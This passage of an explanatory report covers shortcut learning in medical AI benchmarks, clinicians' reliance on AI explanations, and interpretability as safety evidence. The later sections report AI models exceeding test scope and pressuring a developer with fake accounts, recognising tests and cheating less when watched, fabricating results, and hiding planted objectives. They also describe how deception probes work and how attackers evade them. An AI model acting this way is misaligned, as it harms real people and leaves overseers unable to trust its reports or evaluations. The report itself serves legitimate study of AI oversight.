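Many language models now accept images, and companies cite the models' scores on medical exam questions as evidence of skill. Testers can remove the image from a question to check whether the model needs it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with image-based questions from two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

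Many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could answer some of them without the picture, so this result is not necessarily a fault. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the original wrong options had apparently helped it guess the right one. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want it to do.

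In another 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. They also trained a small language model that cannot process images on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from that benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital therefore can't treat a higher score than radiologists on such a benchmark as evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

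Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. They do not claim that models never use images. On a microscopy benchmark, the filter removed 77% of the questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably left behind questions whose wording misleads the models, and the low score is not a clean measure of how well GPT-5.1 interprets images.

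### Changing the answer options

Other tests keep the medical facts and change how the model has to answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models then answered fewer questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, from 63 to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B the largest, from 55 to 29. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models and found that the same change lowered performance more than any other change to the options.

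Hiding the answer options altogether also lowers scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on 2,576 medical questions. The size of the drop varies by benchmark. *Green Shielding* (2026) found a drop of 22.2% on one set of medical questions and 3.9% on another.

These results show that a multiple-choice score overstates how often a model would produce the right diagnosis unaided. They are weaker evidence that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidently rejecting every other option, and a model answering without options can't eliminate wrong answers or guess from a list. Doctors would probably do worse on both versions too. A fair test of understanding would compare the models' drop in score with that of doctors who took the same altered exams.

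Many changes that should not matter have little effect on the newest text models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. The leading models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *Brittlebench* (2026) found no statistically significant overall effect of altered prompts on Claude Opus 4.5.

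Researchers have also overstated some failures. GSM-Symbolic, a widely cited test, seemed to show that models did worse when the details of school mathematics problems changed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, an unintended change that made the arithmetic harder and explained part or all of the decline in several of those models.

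### Erasing the disease from the image

The newest models still have trouble with a stricter test of vision. On 31 October 2026, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Software painted over a polyp, tumour or other lesion with plausible tissue, and the model then had to say whether the lesion was there. In a control image, the software painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Gurram's main measure is

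gap = P(model denies the lesion | lesion erased) − P(model denies the lesion | other tissue erased)

Referring the case to a human counts as a denial. A perfect model would have a gap of 1, and a model that always gave the same answer or reacted equally to both edits would have a gap of 0. The control is essential because one small open model reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions but also missed most of the real ones.

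| Model | Erased lesions it reported | Healthy images in which it reported a lesion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 23% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 28% | 0.31 |
| MedScope-4B | 10% | 8% | 0.76 |

All nine commercial models reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions, although they answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained one. In a smaller test of three of them, instructions to be cautious and larger reasoning budgets did not solve the problem. Gurram trained MedScope-4B, a much smaller model, on similar edited images, which gave it an advantage.

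Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because the software may have left signs of disease in the images. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images were edited, reported a lesion in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Colonoscopy was the only category where their readings suggested the erasures had worked, and there the commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. That is the study's most reliable figure, and it is high enough to rule out relying on these models alone to determine whether a polyp is present.

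A model whose answer is influenced by a disease named in the question may still be able to compare two images well. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), models had to judge whether medical images were correctly aligned, and only the most recent ones did well in most versions of the task.

### Whether explanations expose a wrong distinction

Explanations can help researchers decide what to test. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, which often highlighted the left-right markers. The swapping experiment then confirmed that the markers mattered. But the maps also highlighted the lungs, the diaphragm and the edges of the image, so someone who saw only a map with highlighted lungs could easily have concluded that the network was sound.

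Unlike those researchers, who were looking for faults and could follow up with experiments, a doctor usually has one patient, one map and little time. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors in that position from being misled by a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the likely causes. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

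| | Diagnostic accuracy without explanations | Diagnostic accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations restored only about 2.3 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have helped somewhat or lowered accuracy further. Even a 7.2-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

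According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is a reason to doubt rules, such as the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, that rely on doctors to catch errors by reviewing a program's reasons. The evidence is indirect, though, because the exemption does not cover image analysis.

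Later work has not found a clear benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether the maps helped when the AI was wrong.

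Written explanations may be even harder to judge. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image often described one in detail, and that these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) adds that inexperienced clinicians tend to rely too much on AI because they are worse at spotting errors.

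### The limits of controlled tests

A controlled test works only if someone thinks of the right feature to change. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could have predicted it from the machine used instead of from signs of disease.

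Software can automate part of the search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each test a dataset for a particular type of shortcut. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients in one public COVID-19 collection, but none in three that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second set of networks on infected patients from one of those three collections and uninfected patients from another collection in the same Spanish region. Those networks also did much worse at new hospitals. A dataset with none of the listed shortcuts may still contain others, especially when researchers combine collections.

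A system that passes may also still fail on other cases. MedScope-4B did well on Gurram's main test but found none of 48 collapsed lungs in X-rays from another source. Its initial training included only four images of the condition. After Gurram retrained it with more of these images, it found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients.

Training a system on the test can create a new shortcut. When Gurram trained a version on erased lesions without the control edits, it learned to treat edited images as healthy. After an unfamiliar tool edited some other part of the image, it missed 43% of the lesions that were still there. Adding control edits to the training cut this to between 16% and 23%. Evaluators should therefore ask whether the developer trained the system on the same kind of alteration, and test with at least one kind that was not in the training. A model that can recognise a test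 may also behave differently in use.

Some shortcuts keep working at new hospitals, so testing there may not reveal them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a network could use sex to improve its score in both.

Whether such a shortcut does harm depends on how the model is used, as London argued about the pneumonia network. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that an unrepaired pneumonia model would suit health insurers but not doctors deciding on treatment. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that is harder to excuse. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to look for the drain. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set had drains, such a network could find those 80% and miss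 every patient not yet treated. It might do equally well at any hospital that treats patients the same way. Testers could expose the shortcut by counting untreated patients separately or by painting out the drains.

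## Evidence from inside the model

Controlled tests work best when testers know which feature to change and the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. With general-purpose AI models, often neither condition holds. Some researchers therefore examine a model's internal activity for evidence of what it would do in situations that nobody has tested.

### Harms without a track record

No human benchmark exists for a model that deceives its developers or helps somebody build a biological weapon. Such harms are rare or have not happened yet, and some would be too severe to wait for statistics on them before trying to prevent them.

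Other harms take a form that nobody thought to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Nine in 43 is a high rate, but Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

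Newer models behaved better in tests, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, so more results of the same kind would not show which is correct.

The second explanation is plausible because models have become good at recognising tests. In the 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close to people at this, and both did better with transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than with transcripts of ordinary chats. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified a web-search benchmark while taking it and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its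 internal representations, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### From a representation to a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to use internal evidence to show that an AI agent will not take a drastic action, such as deleting a user's files, without approval. The argument has four steps:

1. **The model represents the distinction.** Some pattern in its activations has to differ between approved and unapproved actions. Researchers need examples that differ in approval but are otherwise alike, because a pattern that tracks the length of the conversation could look the same.
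2. **The representation affects what the model does.** Researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the agent goes ahead or holds back accordingly. They also need to try random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter an output.
3. **It does so across conditions.** The same intervention has to work in other languages, in long sessions and on unfamiliar tasks.
4. **Nothing else overrides it.** Researchers have to account for whatever else could determine the action.

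Waymo's school-bus fault shows why the last step matters, because another rule overrode the cars' correct response to the bus.

An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the four steps can be at least 80% confident in the conclusion, because the doubts add up to at most 20%. If the assessor is only 70% confident that nothing overrides the representation, that minimum falls to 55%. This step is usually the weakest because it is a claim about the whole model, while researchers can establish the others by studying one part of it.

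### What each method takes in and returns

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation.

| Method | What researchers put in | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from labelled examples | A score for how likely a new activation is to carry the labelled fact |
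| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of unlabelled activations | A dictionary of features, many of which people can name |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description in words |
| Activation patching | Two runs of the model, and a place to copy an activation from one to the other | The change in the model's output |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt | A diagram of the features that led to the answer |
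| Proof of performance | The model's weights, a proposed mechanism and an exact definition of the task | A guaranteed minimum accuracy |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Researchers choose the weights that best separate their labelled examples. A high score on new examples shows that the information is available inside the model, not that the model uses it.

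Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They address a difficulty called superposition, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, explains in plain terms. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of features from a long dictionary, with a penalty during training for using too many at once:

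a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here each d is a feature's fixed direction and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The approximation leaves an error that no feature explains. The dictionary is also incomplete. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the total is one billion, researchers had found about 3% of them.

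A newer tool produces sentences instead of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description might include plausible details that the activation does not contain. The researchers found that the descriptions still became more informative over training, and they checked their main examples with other methods.

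Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's behavior. Researchers might run the agent once with the user's approval to delete files and once without it, then copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the agent now deletes the files in the second run, the copied activation carries information that the model acts on.

Circuit tracing is meant to recover a whole chain of such steps. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic's researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Each trace covers one prompt, and the researchers said in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

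Proofs offer the strongest guarantee, but only for tiny models so far. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied models trained to pick the largest number in a short list. If a list has four numbers with 64 possible values each, running a model on all 16.8 million lists would prove its accuracy. Researchers who understand the mechanism can prove a minimum accuracy with less computation, but their explanation never covers every small irregularity in the weights. The proof must therefore assume that these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and nobody has defined exactly which answers would be deceptive.

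### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and tested whether auditors could find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model to exploit them. The model went on to exploit flaws that were described in its training text but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

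Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

Seth and Sankarapu treat the game as a positive case for internal evidence, and it shows that auditors with good access can find an objective that a model is trained to hide. It is weaker evidence of how much interpretability contributed, because the unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the invented flaws. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team.

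Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly separate the two kinds of access. On an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate deliberately misaligned models, agents using natural language autoencoders did better than agents using other tools, and could succeed without access to the training data.

A safety argument needs a harder test than either exercise, because the teams knew there was something to find and could stop once they found it. An auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop a search that has found nothing. A useful extension would be to give auditors a mix of models with and without planted objectives, then count both the objectives they miss and the ones they report in clean models.

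### Probes that look for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used simple training examples, such as statements the model produced when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

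These are good results, particularly because the test cases differed from the training examples. But a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a widely used model. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, a probe that catches 95% of deception would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 would be correct. A company could use such a probe to choose responses for a slower check, but blocking every flagged response would annoy many users.

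Probes are also limited by the labels they are trained on. Researchers knew which responses were deceptive because they had given the instructions or built the scenario. A probe trained on these labels may detect something else those cases share, such as the model playing a role, and miss other kinds of deception. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues tested several lie detectors on a wider range of lies. They found that the detectors systematically missed some, especially lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, for which internal evidence would be most useful.

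### Hazards a clinical model represented but did not report

A probe can also succeed where the model fails. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two small language models 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients. Physicians had judged that 144 involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and 256 did not. Qwen 2.5 7B reported 65 of the hazards (45.1%). A probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The 53-point gap that others have cited is the difference between that AUC, expressed as 98.2%, and the 45.1% of hazards the model reported.

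An AUC is not the share of hazards caught, but the difference matters little here. Qwen raised false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe would catch about 97% of hazards, assuming its scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal spread.

How the researchers counted Qwen's answers matters more. Their software looked for keywords and missed some answers that recommended urgent action in other words. A refined version counted Qwen as reporting 72.9% of the hazards, which cuts the gap to about 25 points.

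The probe may also have used a shortcut. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether a case was written for the study would have an AUC of about 0.83, much as Zech's pneumonia network scored well by detecting which hospital an image came from. The probe did considerably better, so it probably detected something about the hazards too. Testing it separately on the written cases and the real messages would show how well it distinguishes hazards without the shortcut.

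Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the information. They changed named medical concepts inside Steerling-8B, a model whose design routes its computation through such concepts, and used several methods on Qwen:

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct reports lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
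| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at its strongest | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at standard strength | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at its strongest | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering vector is the average difference between Qwen's activations when it reported a hazard and when it missed one. Adding it at ten times the standard strength worked best and raised the number of hazards Qwen reported from 65 to 80, which was still only 56% of them. These counts don't include harmless cases, where steering could also cause more false alarms.

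The random controls are the most instructive part of the table. Changing hazard concepts in Steerling corrected 17 missed hazards, but changing random concepts corrected more. Without that comparison, the 17 corrections might have looked like evidence that the hazard concepts affect the model's answers. A regulator who reads that a developer "steered" a model should ask for the results of random steering as well.

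The study is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues had to train their own on text from only 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features for each token, far more than researchers usually aim for. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their typical hazard levels changed none of the model's answers. A better autoencoder might have worked, or later layers may have cancelled the change, as the researchers suggest.

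Other researchers have had more success finding what comes between a representation and an action. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe detected an internal tendency to refuse a harmful request. This tendency dropped sharply just before the model began its answer. The study traced the drop to a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and disabling some of them made the models refuse more often.

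Basu and colleagues also suggest a use for the probe that doesn't require steering. A hospital could run it alongside the model and send a case to a nurse when the probe detects a hazard that the model has not reported. The hospital could then judge the probe like any other diagnostic test, by its error rate on new patients.

### Internal checks before release

Anthropic now includes internal evidence in its system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a whole section on such evidence, including large-scale monitoring of activations during training. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.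 It did so more often in the scenarios where a wrong answer would matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a more detailed inspection. An investigator built from Claude read transcripts with a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the autoencoder's readouts differed from the model's words. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

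In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It reported that one of them "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had no way to run code. Anyone who knew this could have caught the false claim without looking inside the model. The readouts at "wins decisively" described an invented experiment, which adds evidence that the model was not simply mistaken about what it had done. A developer would fix the cause of a fabricated report differently from the cause of a mistaken one.

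Another transcript covered many simulated months of conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but several readouts described it as a graded exercise. This makes the good behaviour weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user, though it does not show that the model would treat one worse.

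The inspection also found cases where the model took an important step the user had not requested, while the readouts described the user as having approved it. This is a problem for any argument that an agent respects approval, because the agent's representation of approval could control its actions and the agent could still delete the files if that representation is wrong.

Anthropic concluded that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment. But the investigator worked mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so the findings don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and the released version may differ. Claude also did most of the checking. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had produced it. That bias is too small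 to explain much, but the conclusions would be more reassuring if outside investigators with different tools also reached them.

The same card raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models' behaviour therefore prompted the change, regardless of what their internals had shown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind such estimates claim by claim. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

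Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the system card, an AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so the figures do not form a single trend.

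cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because a score of 6 means that a judge saw a connection between a readout and a choice, and only an intervention could show that one caused the other. Anthropic ran such an intervention in 2025, when its researchers suppressed representations related to artificial scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some settings, the model then misbehaved more.

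Developers can also estimate the effect from behaviour alone, by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating, and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, a developer whose tests are recognisable as tests could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five, or more if the model sometimes recognised the test without the added line.

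### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

In April 2025, Amodei argued for interpretability on the grounds that a deceptive model deceives people through its outputs, so its outputs are poor evidence of its honesty. He compared testing for deception by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. He expected this within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

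Neel Nanda, who leads a team of interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, used to find this reasoning persuasive. Soon after Amodei's essay, he argued that its proponents take the faults of behavioural tests seriously but assume that researchers will overcome equally deep faults in interpretability. Superposition makes models hard to read, and the tools introduce errors. Most importantly, nobody knows how to prove that something is absent, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place.

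If a dictionary of features covers only 3% of a model's concepts, and a hidden objective is as likely to be included as any other concept, researchers will miss it 97% of the time. They may do better with concepts the model uses constantly, because those appear often in the autoencoder's training data. But a model might use a hidden objective only rarely, and then it could be among the last concepts they find.

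Nanda also thinks behavioural methods have more potential than Amodei allows. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it to include the conclusion that the model is not being tested. They can put the same questions to many copies of a model and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations designed to get a deceptive model to reveal itself. He expects neither these methods nor interpretability to be highly reliable against systems much more intelligent than people. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

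The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because detecting most problems is a much lower standard than stopping 99.9% of catastrophes. Nanda wants developers to keep using interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and internal checks miss 30%. If the misses are independent, both checks fail for only 3%. If the internal checks miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, adding them catches no more deceptive models. How much internal checks add to a safety case therefore depends less on their accuracy than on whether they miss different models from the behavioural tests. Developers could measure this by planting objectives in models and comparing which ones each check misses.

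Anthropic has since moved from dictionaries of features to circuits and then to readouts in words, and made them part of its checks before release. Google DeepMind's researchers reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. They shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to developing methods that help with particular tasks. Seth and Sankarapu call this change a pragmatic turn and note that Anthropic is an exception.

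So far the record fits Nanda's view somewhat better. Internal checks have turned up real faults, but in its recent cards Anthropic uses them to interpret behaviour that other monitoring had flagged, and does not rely on them to certify that a model is honest. Nanda did make an exception to his forecast for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research. Claude already does much of the reading for Anthropic's inspections. If AI systems could examine every feature of a model, the search for faults would be far more complete, but people would have to trust the systems doing it.

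### When the inputs or the model change

Internal evidence can fail to carry over to new conditions in several ways.

Probes can lose accuracy on new data. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data but failed on simple negations of them. A probe that detected truth should also work on negations, so these had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the original statements. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

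An explanation may also be valid only for the inputs that researchers studied. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, by collecting the sentences that activated each one most strongly. The same neuron seemed to represent one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another, so researchers who used only one collection would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a circuit diagram for the capital of Texas is evidence about that prompt, and researchers have to trace many more before claiming that the model generally answers geography questions this way.

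Attackers can look for inputs that produce harmful behaviour without triggering the probe meant to detect it. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could often reduce the share of harmful activity a probe caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with 90% of the harmful requests. A probe that works on ordinary users may therefore give little protection against someone who has studied it.

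Further training does not always change the underlying mechanism. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that training a model on arithmetic made it better at tracking which object was in which box, but that it used essentially the same circuit as before. Less reassuringly, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that in small models, training that seemed to remove an ability often left it in place and added a thin layer of processing that suppressed it. A little more training brought the ability back.

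The second result is a reason for caution about reusing internal evidence after an update. A probe for user approval might still look accurate because the representation it reads is unchanged, even though a new process now decides what the agent does. Only repeating the intervention would reveal that the representation no longer controlled the action. Developers could automate a set of such interventions and run it on every new version. Like repeating old driving tests, this would help justify the assessor's confidence that an update has made nothing worse.

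Developers can also make a probe less reliable by training the model against it. If they penalise activations that the probe links to deception, the model may become more honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way that the probe does not detect. Either change would lower the probe's alarm rate, so a lower rate would not show which had happened. To keep internal evidence useful, developers therefore have to hold some probes back from training.

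## What surveys and experiments say people demand

People who ride in robotaxis or wait for scan results have views on what an AI system should offer before they rely on it, though few of them will look at a probe or a crash benchmark. Researchers have asked people about those views and have also had them choose between accuracy and explanation.

### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain. The researchers first asked how important it was to be able to explain a system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 3.70 among 258 people in the US and 3.68 among 246 in Britain. Respondents rated explanations most important for decisions such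 as parole and least important for organising photographs.

To find out why, the researchers gave 84 people several versions of five uses of AI, such as allocating vaccines. Raising the stakes increased the importance people placed on explanations by 0.85 points, or 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Making the resource scarce increased it by 0.49 points, or 0.19 standard deviations.

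Other participants moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Among 1,344 Americans, the average answer was about 0.23 standard deviations from the midpoint, on the accuracy side. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 59% of them favoured accuracy.

High stakes and scarcity, which had made people want explanations more, also strengthened their preference for accuracy over explanations. The two results are compatible, since someone with more to lose can want both more and still prefer accuracy when forced to choose. But the shifts towards accuracy were small. They were 0.12 standard deviations for stakes and 0.09 for scarcity among the 112 people who each saw every version, and only 0.06 and 0.03 among the 1,344 who each saw one.

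The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy, because a system with no accuracy is useless however well anyone can explain it. A hospital is more likely to choose between programs that are right 95% and 92% of the time. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. The scenarios also treated accuracy as fixed. People who learned that accuracy might fall at another hospital could reasonably care more about how the system worked.

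When people had longer to think, their answers depended on the field. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people that each met for five days and compared three AI systems. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare. In the other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. For example, a rejected job applicant who is told the reason can use it to prepare for the next interview. With only 36 jurors, the result is suggestive at best, but it resembles the exception that Babic and colleagues make for systems that allocate something between people.

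### How much safer than human drivers

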